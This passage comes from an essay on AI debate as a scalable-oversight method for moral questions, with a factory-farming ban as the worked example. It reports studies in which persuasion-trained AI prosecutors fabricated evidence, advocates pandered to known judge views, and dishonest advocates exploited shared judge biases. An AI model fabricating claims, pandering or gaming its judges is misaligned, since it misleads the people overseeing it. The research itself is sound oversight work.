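People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just shown that it had worsened in Bangkok. Half of 38 students chose Manila over Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City as the best city to cite in reply. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. A city's location has no bearing on the question, but someone who responds to Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that Manila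 would not have helped.

A reader of the farming debate could use the same reasoning. If one advocate describes life in a crate and the other replies about the price of bacon, she may suspect that the second has no good answer about crates. This works best if both advocates are told beforehand that she will interpret an off-topic reply this way.

Turning this into a simple rule is harder. If the rule can only require an advocate to answer a city in the Far East with another city there, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the listener is wrong in seven cases. That is worse than hearing one advocate, who could be required to name two cities from the same group. The model also does not allow for moral considerations that differ in weight.

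### Limits on length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had no measurable advantage over elite debaters when it wrote at roughly their length and speed. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, a critic without a word limit learned to win by writing more and more. Irving and colleagues suggested short statements because, if a very capable AI could manipulate people through text alone, it would probably need many sentences to do it, and its opponent could warn them before it finished.

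An advocate can get round a word limit with an allusion. "Remember what happened to eggs" is only five words, but the opposing advocate may need fifty to explain what actually happened. A strict limit also favours positions with simple arguments.

Limiting the number of claims might work better than limiting the number of words, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was the better predictor of persuasion. Each advocate could make three claims per turn and explain them properly, although someone would have to stop it from packing several claims into one sentence. A designer could also slow the debate down by making readers wait a minimum time before moving on from each turn, as Liu and colleagues did, although this wouldn't ensure that readers use the time to think.

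### Checking quotations and facts

Software can check whether a quotation is genuine, and a third party can check whether a study exists and supports the claim it is cited for. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show what may happen when nobody penalises advocates for making things up. They trained small AI models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could identify claims that the list did not support. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much it raised an AI juror's estimate of the chance of conviction.

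When the juror started at 10%, training raised the number of claims the prosecutors invented from about one per trial to more than six. In a case based on an 1804 murder trial, in which a man had been killed during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the AI prosecutor falsely claimed that the record showed nobody had reported a phantom that night. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so asking an advocate to check itself is a poor substitute for having someone else check it.

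The experiment suggests how to enforce the rule. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining penalties for misconduct with guidance on acceptable methods and a few examples of clean arguments. Making the models better at detecting fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. There was no defence lawyer to object, so the experiment doesn't show how a debate would have gone.

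Checking for invented facts can miss distortions of real ones, and the prosecutors also produced more of those. A checker that looks for context as well as accuracy would catch some of them. Strict checking could also skew a moral dispute. Published figures on pork prices are easier to verify than claims about what a sow feels, so a strict checker could remove more from the case for a ban than from the case against it.

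### Rewriting both cases in one neutral style

A third AI could rewrite both advocates' statements before the reader sees them. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), a paper about imitating writers, contains an instruction that would suit this task: "Avoid figurative language, emotional tone, or persuasive elements."

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) tested whether an AI can change the emotion in an argument without changing its content. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, including 50 pairs from British parliamentary debates on bills about families and animals. GPT-4o then made emotional arguments calmer and calm arguments more emotional. People compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and rated the similarity of their content 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant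 the same claims with minor differences.

In more than half of Chen and Eger's comparisons, changing the emotion did not change which argument people found more convincing. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt, especially in the political debates. Neutral rewriting would therefore probably change some verdicts. The study can't show whether it would improve them, because both arguments in each pair supported the same side.

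An advocate that had information about the rewriting could choose facts that remain vivid in any style. The rewriter would also have a lot of power over the argument, because deleting "cruel" as emotional language might delete the moral claim the advocate was trying to prove.

### Answering questions and objections

Cross-examination lets an opponent or judge ask an advocate what it meant. Asking questions did not change human judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, although a skilled opponent might ask better questions.

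A designer could also require advocates to answer objections. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten AI models held 60 debates about public policy. Their rebuttals had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it, and the AI judges considered which arguments each side had left unanswered. The quotation rule makes it harder to attack a distorted version of the opponent's view. Whether it led to better verdicts is unknown, since the study was about the models' confidence.

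Irving and colleagues wanted something close to the opposite, a rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win. Such a rule could work in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. One advocate names three of the five considerations as favouring its side, and its opponent wins by proving that any of the three doesn't. The listener then never makes a mistake, because an advocate can name three true points if and only if most of the five favour its side. But this depends on the considerations having equal weight.

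As a compromise, moral debates could let each advocate choose one objection per round that its opponent must answer. But an unscrupulous advocate would choose the objection that takes longest to untangle, and its opponent could give a reply that only looks like an answer.

The duty to answer might also favour the status quo. In Spiegler's model in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, arguments against an option affect the outcome of a debate more than arguments for it. Some objections help the status quo even though they apply to both it and a sweeping reform. So requiring the ban's opponent to defend present-day farms may not remove the bias.

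### Conceding points and choosing sides

If advocates may choose their side and admit weaknesses, none of them has to defend something it considers false. Concessions can also be informative. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a debate in which an advocate may point out considerations against its own side can be free of mistakes, even though each advocate makes only one move.

AI advocates may not notice when they ought to concede. Prasad and Nguyen had models privately estimate their chance of winning a debate. The average rose from 73% after the opening statements to 83% after the final ones, and in 62% of the debates both sides ended up at least 75% sure they would win. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57%. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge their chances better.

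A developer could make conceding more attractive by penalising a withdrawn claim less than a refuted one, but advocates might then concede trivial points to look honest. Irving and colleagues suggest using a different advocate for each turn, so that the advocate in round seven has no reason to defend a mistake from round two. But the judge would then have to score every statement separately, a task they compare to asking an amateur which move lost a game of Go.

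Assigning advocates their positions makes more sense for someone who wants to hear the whole argument, while letting them choose is better for training an AI to give honest answers.

### Hiding the judge's views

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, advocates often pandered to a judge whose views they thought they knew. In 2026, the researchers asked human judges for their views before the debate and did not show the advocates the answers.

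Hiding this information stops an advocate from pandering to an individual reader, but not to the average one. An advocate trained on thousands of verdicts could learn that most people like bacon without knowing anything about its current reader. The rule also prevents some useful arguments, because an advocate can't show a reader that two of her beliefs conflict unless it knows what they are. The rule could still allow details of what she knows about farming, so that the advocate doesn't explain pig breeding to a vet.

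### Finding the point of disagreement

Prasad and Nguyen's advocates had to label the support for each claim as evidence or principle, then use their final speeches to identify the main points of disagreement. Liu and colleagues had advocates present facts before making any accusation. Neither experiment tested whether these rules improved verdicts.

A moral debate could require both advocates to say whether they would change sides if a particular claim turned out to be false. If neither would, their disagreement doesn't depend on that claim, however long they argue about it. An advocate might lie about this, or choose a point of disagreement on which it has the better slogans. Factual and moral claims are also hard to separate when they use words such as "cruel", which both describe and judge.

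The last rule requires each advocate to state its principle and apply it to a case chosen by its opponent. The advocate must then accept what the principle implies, revise the principle, or explain why the case is different. Nobody appears to have tested this as a rule for AI debate.

The easiest way to evade the rule is to state a principle so vague that no case is awkward for it, such as "We should avoid unnecessary suffering." The principle therefore has to be definite enough to imply an answer. Even then, the rule favours advocates who hold a simple doctrine and will accept any consequence of it.

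### A short exchange, before and after

Suppose two advocates debate a ban on factory farming (the figures in this example are invented). The supporter writes: "Picture a sow who has never taken three steps in a row. She bites the bars until her mouth bleeds. There are 600,000 like her tonight, and we put them there to save pennies on a sausage. Slurry poisons the rivers. Our grandchildren will ask us how we slept."

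The opponent answers: "It is easy to be noble with other people's money. A ban adds £20 a month to the food bill of a mother already skipping meals. It closes farms that families have run for a century. It sends our pork trade to countries where nobody inspects anything. Next they'll come for your eggs. Pigs are not people, and hungry children are."

**With a limit of 40 words,** both advocates keep their most vivid lines. The supporter keeps the sow, the bleeding mouth, the number and the sausage, and the opponent keeps the mother, the foreign farms and the last sentence. The reader no longer has to think about grandchildren or eggs, but she also doesn't hear about the polluted rivers, which may be a good reason for a ban.

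After neutral rewriting, the supporter's case becomes: "About 600,000 sows live in crates that prevent them from walking. Some injure their mouths on the bars. The crates make pork slightly cheaper." The opponent's case becomes: "A ban would raise food bills by £20 a month, which poor households could least afford. Some production would move to countries with weaker inspection. Human welfare matters more than animal welfare."

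The advocates' disagreement about the price is now easier to see, since a saving of pennies on a sausage is hard to reconcile with £20 a month. But the rewriter had to guess what "Pigs are not people" meant. The opponent may have meant that pigs don't matter at all, which is much more controversial than putting people first.

**Separating facts from values** identifies two factual disputes, about prices and imports, which the reader could research or leave to experts. Each advocate then says what would or wouldn't change its position. The supporter would still want the ban if it cost £20 a month. The opponent would accept the ban if the government compensated poor households. The price therefore matters less than it seemed, and the main disagreement is whether poor families should have to pay for better treatment of pigs. The reader might also notice a policy that neither side had proposed,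 which is to ban the practice and compensate poor households.

An opponent arguing only to win would not have made that admission. It would have insisted that everything depended on the price, because it had a frightening number to cite there.

**Applying the principles to awkward cases** tests the reasons that remain. The supporter's principle is that people shouldn't make animals suffer to get cheaper food. Its opponent points out that harvesting wheat kills mice, and that gentler methods would make bread more expensive. The supporter replies that a quick accidental death is different from a lifetime in a crate, and narrows its principle to deliberate confinement. The opponent's principle is that the needs of poor families come before the suffering of animals. When asked whether this also justifies selling cheap meat from dogs kept in identical crates, the opponent replies that dogs are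 companions. The reader has to decide whether that difference justifies treating pigs worse.

By the end, she has a much clearer question to answer, but very little sense of what life in the crate is like.

### When feeling is part of the case

That loss is the main objection to rules against rhetoric. To decide how much a sow's confinement matters, the reader needs some idea of what it is like for the sow. "Never taken three steps in a row" may convey this better than "crates that prevent them from walking", although both describe the same restriction. When Frederick Douglass published his account of his life as a slave in 1845, his readers presumably already knew that slaveholders whipped people. A neutral summary that included this fact would still have left out much of what made the book worth reading.

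Chen and Eger point out that an appeal to emotion isn't necessarily a fallacy. Strong feelings also don't always make people reason worse. Irving and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions made people less likely to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion.

A rule against emotional language would also affect the two sides unequally. Much of the case for a ban concerns what individual animals go through, while much of the case against it concerns prices and jobs, which sound much the same in a neutral style. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal could reasonably object that the rule excludes her side's evidence by treating it as mere rhetoric.

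But putting no limit on appeals to emotion isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side has the more vivid story. The sow's story has about the same effect whether there are 600 like her or 600,000. And an advocate free to choose its own example will look for the worst farm in the country.

A better rule would allow vivid description but not let the advocates choose the examples. A third party could pick a farm and a low-income household at random, then describe a day in the life of one of the farm's sows and a week of the family's shopping. Both descriptions could be as moving as the facts allow. The reader would see them alongside the neutral arguments and the national totals, so she would know both what the harm was like and how much of it there was.

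Someone would still have to decide which lives to describe. The farmer who would lose his business has a claim to be included, and so perhaps does a pig on the foreign farm that would replace his.

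## How should judges be chosen, prepared and combined?

Rules for advocates achieve little if the judge simply believes what she wanted to hear. Irving and colleagues listed five possible remedies for this in 2018:

1. Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
2. Find out who judges well and give those people more weight.
3. Improve the instructions and the conditions in which people judge.
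4. Find out which questions people can't judge with confidence.
5. Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

They cited some encouraging research on this tendency, known as belief bias. In 1997, Stanovich and West found that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who would show it. Kahan found in 2014 that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions tell them to answer with what is known instead of what they believe. Studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure affects the bias.

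A designer could apply Kahan's idea to the factual part of the farming debate by asking the judge what the inspection reports show before asking whether she supports a ban. But there is no similar way to ask her what is known about how much a pig matters. Practice on debates with known answers can show her that she trusts confident speakers too much, but nobody can tell her that she got the moral question about pigs wrong. Long experience with moral arguments doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since the order of the cases swayed specialists in ethics too.

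### Three judges instead of one

In their October 2026 study of debates about science and technology, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately, then worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

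Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the panel. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, people were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. So voting added roughly four percentage points. The weights added even less, giving the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

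The groups' starting beliefs mattered far more. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had begun with a true general belief about the subject, but only 42% of the time where most had begun with a false one. That 42% was up from 19% before the debate, but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why shared mistakes survive a vote

Suppose each judge gets 30% of her verdicts wrong. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a panel of three goes wrong only when at least two of them happen to err at once:

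3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%

Now suppose that one debate in five contains a trick that fools everyone, and that in the other debates each judge errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each judge is still wrong 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but adding judges does much less good:

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, partly shared mistakes |
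|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 20% |

The column for independent mistakes illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, but if each is more likely to be wrong, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews the theorem, along with versions for judges who differ in ability or influence one another.

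*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for the general case. The variance of a panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

where K is the number of judges, ε is how often each one errs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is zero, the variance keeps shrinking as the panel grows. When ρ is one, extra judges change nothing. If ρ is about 0.44, nine judges are worth only two independent ones.

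Combining AI judges into a panel appears to add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI models provide only about two independent votes, and that established ways of combining the votes can't make up the loss. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best model alone.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that systematic errors in judging can let a dishonest advocate win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. If a single judge is biased towards family farms, an advocate only has to mention one. If the judge is joined by a juror who is impressed by statistics and another who is impressed by short sentences, the advocate needs several tricks at once and has limited space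 for them. But if all the jurors share the same bias, the jury is no harder to fool than one person, and training will tend to teach advocates to exploit whatever weakness most jurors share.

A designer can at least prevent judges from sharing some known biases. Half the panel could read the ban's supporter first, and the other half its opponent. Half could read that the law frees 200,000 sows, and half that it leaves 400,000 in crates. An order or framing effect would then push the two halves in opposite directions. This doesn't work for biases nobody has noticed, or for those that don't depend on how the case is presented, such as a liking for bacon.

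*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead assumes that people are wrong about a small share of questions and that nobody knows which. One advocate tries to prove a claim, and its opponent may overrule the judge on that share of questions, choosing the ones that most damage the first advocate's argument. If both advocates have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that would survive those changes.

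A judge's accuracy depends on which questions one counts. She may be right about 99% of the moral questions that come up in ordinary life and still be wrong about most of the strange ones that skilled advocates steer her towards. Many moral arguments also rest on one or two intuitions, such as that a pig's pain matters, and would fail if the opponent could overrule those intuitions.

### When the judges confer

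In Carro and colleagues' study, some people read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, as jurors would. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among those who had started with a false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68 out of 100. Having people confer with two AI models after the debate made no significant difference either.

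The researchers also ran all-AI panels, telling each judge to start from either a true or a false general belief. No method significantly improved on the answers these panels gave before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, from 49.0% before conferring to 44.0% afterward.

The trouble was conformity. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Conformity would do little harm if mistaken judges gave way more readily than correct ones, but in uniform panels the opposite happened:

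| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal in mixed panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. Conferring raised the accuracy of those panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, although their accuracy had been 61.3% before they read the debate. The mixed panels varied in both personas and models, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. The judges' beliefs were also assigned in their instructions, and a model may keep a false belief because it was told to hold it.

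For a moral debate, the safest procedure is probably to have the judges vote privately, discuss the question, and vote again, and then to publish both sets of votes. If a lone dissenter on the farming ban joins the majority after the discussion, readers can at least see the change and ask why.

### Who judges well in ethics?

Weights can matter a great deal when judges differ in ability. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so asking the best judge alone would be better. A record of past verdicts can identify that judge on factual questions, but no such record exists for moral questions.

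Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote. In ethics, this would reward conventional opinions. If most members of a panel discount pigs' interests because they enjoy pork, the one member who weighs those interests correctly would lose influence for disagreeing.

A judge's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after they talked to a single consultant, but they became no more accurate. On a moral question, the most confident judge may never have heard a good case for the other side.

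A test of open-mindedness looks more promising. Irving and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Torrens in which people who could think of alternative versions of a premise showed less belief bias. A designer could also give each judge an ideological Turing test, which asks her to pass for a supporter of the side she rejects. Passing would show that she understood both cases, but not that she would weigh them well.

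In the comments on UK AISI's post, a reader asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers to compare against. That could work in ethics if the aim is a verdict people would endorse on reflection, because judges would score well by quickly reaching the view that these teams reach slowly. A moral realist would want a reason to expect the slower verdicts to be closer to the truth.

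It seems best to weight judges differently on factual and moral questions. Judges with a good record on facts could have more say about whether a ban would raise prices, while everyone has an equal vote on how much a higher price matters. The moral votes are equal because nobody has shown whose moral views are better, even if some are.

A minimum standard is also easier to defend than a scale of weights. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate improved on consultancy when the AI judge was above a certain level of capability. With human judges, a designer could ask a few questions about what each advocate said and exclude anyone who hadn't followed. Beyond that minimum, careful selection may matter less in debate than in other formats, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges differed less in accuracy after debates than after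 consultancies.

### Whose moral outlooks should a panel include?

A random sample of the public is the obvious choice of judges, but a small sample will often leave out people with minority views. If one person in fifty thinks that using animals for food is wrong in itself, more than three-quarters of random twelve-person panels will include nobody who thinks so.

Reserving a seat for each serious outlook solves that problem, but it gives whoever draws up the list a large influence on the result, as with panels of AI personas. A view held by one person in fifty might also get one vote in six. A designer could instead have people from every outlook question the advocates, but leave the vote to a random sample that has heard their questions.

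The people a decision affects also have a claim to be included, such as farmers, slaughterhouse workers and families on tight budgets. The pigs are affected too, and since they can't vote, someone could sit on the panel on their behalf. However, a member appointed to protect one party's interests is closer to an advocate than a judge.

To protect against shared mistakes, judges also need to differ in the ways that could bias their verdict. A panel judging whether it is wrong to eat pork could have members of every religion, age group and political party, nearly all of whom eat pork and would prefer not to feel guilty about it. Adding a few vegetarians wouldn't remove this bias, and they have a reason to want the opposite verdict. Reporting the two groups' votes separately would be more informative.

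Someone making up her own mind doesn't need a representative panel, because its verdict doesn't bind her. She can learn more from which judges changed their minds than from the verdict. An argument for the ban that persuaded several ranchers deserves a closer look than one that pleased people who already supported the ban, although rhetoric can sway ranchers too.

### AI judges and neutrality

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead. These judges have been unreliable on questions without an agreed answer, in ways that are hard to diagnose.

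Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decide their 60 policy debates. The researchers had worded the motions to be fair to both sides, yet the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates. The jury was unanimous only 38.3% of the time, and resubmitting the same debate could produce a different verdict. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain the bias and did not rely on the jury for their main findings.

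The jury may not have been biased towards the opposition. There were only six motions, and the opposition might have had the better case on four or five of them, or the judges may have been wary of change. Without an answer key, reversing each motion would be a useful test. If the jury rejects both "ban factory farming" and "keep factory farming legal", it is favouring the opposition rather than a policy.

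In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay neutral on about 900 questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 or earlier. They were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but much more likely to pick a side when they compared or scored arguments for the two sides, or judged a debate between two other models. For example, a model might say that whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends depends on the person, then declare a winner after a debate on the same question.

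This isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge can think a question is open and still think that one advocate argued better. The danger is that someone will mistake the judge's view of who argued better for an answer to the question. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating, which suggests that the debates often made little difference. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer would need to test that before letting one judge the farming debate or chair a discussion of it.

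### What form should the verdict take?

Developers need a simple verdict for training because they have to turn it into a reward, but a person who is deliberating can use a more detailed judgment than the name of a winner.

The easiest thing to add to a verdict is the judge's degree of confidence. On factual questions, this helps to identify verdicts that deserve less trust. On a moral question, however, "70% in favour of a ban" is ambiguous, because the judge may be unsure whether the ban is right, or quite sure that the reasons for it are slightly stronger. A form should ask separately how confident she is and how much stronger she finds the reasons on one side.

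Readers would learn more from a list of cruxes, the points on which the verdict depends. One judge might write that she supports the ban as long as imports don't replace the banned pork. Anyone who later learns whether they do can update the verdict without holding another debate.

Lists of cruxes raise a difficulty when several judges vote. Suppose three judges agree that a ban is justified only if the suffering outweighs the cost and the ban would actually reduce the suffering:

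| Judge | Does the suffering outweigh the cost? | Would a ban reduce it? | Support the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. No judge has made a mistake, but the panel will support or oppose the ban depending on whether it votes on the premises or the conclusion. A designer has to choose which to vote on beforehand or publish the whole table.

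The judge's last option is to give no verdict. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance fine, whereas successful lies could be disastrous. The form has to list this option, since Radharapu and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral unless they offered neutrality as a choice. To keep the judge from using it to avoid hard decisions, the form could require the judge to state what is missing. "I don't know what happened to imports elsewhere" gives the reader something to look up, and "I can't weigh the sow against the food bill" shows her where she has to decide for herself.

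### Deciding again later

Judges are probably most impressionable just after a debate ends. In their debates about stories, Michael and colleagues found that about 8% of the wrong verdicts came from judges who changed their minds and ended the debate before the other side could respond. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds. They didn't test this rule, but it would take little extra effort.

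The case for waiting days or weeks is less clear. None of the debate experiments described so far had judges decide again after such a delay. In the experiments with a single chatbot, the effects on people's moral views lasted at least two weeks, so a week's wait may do little to weaken an advocate's influence.

A second verdict from the same person adds little as an extra vote. If her errors on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.8, two verdicts are worth about 1.1 independent ones by the formula in *SLMJury*. For the delay to help, she needs something new to consider. She could write down her verdict and reasons, read the best objection to those reasons a week later, and decide again before looking at what she wrote. If she has changed her mind, the later verdict isn't automatically better, but she has learned that the question was closer than it seemed.
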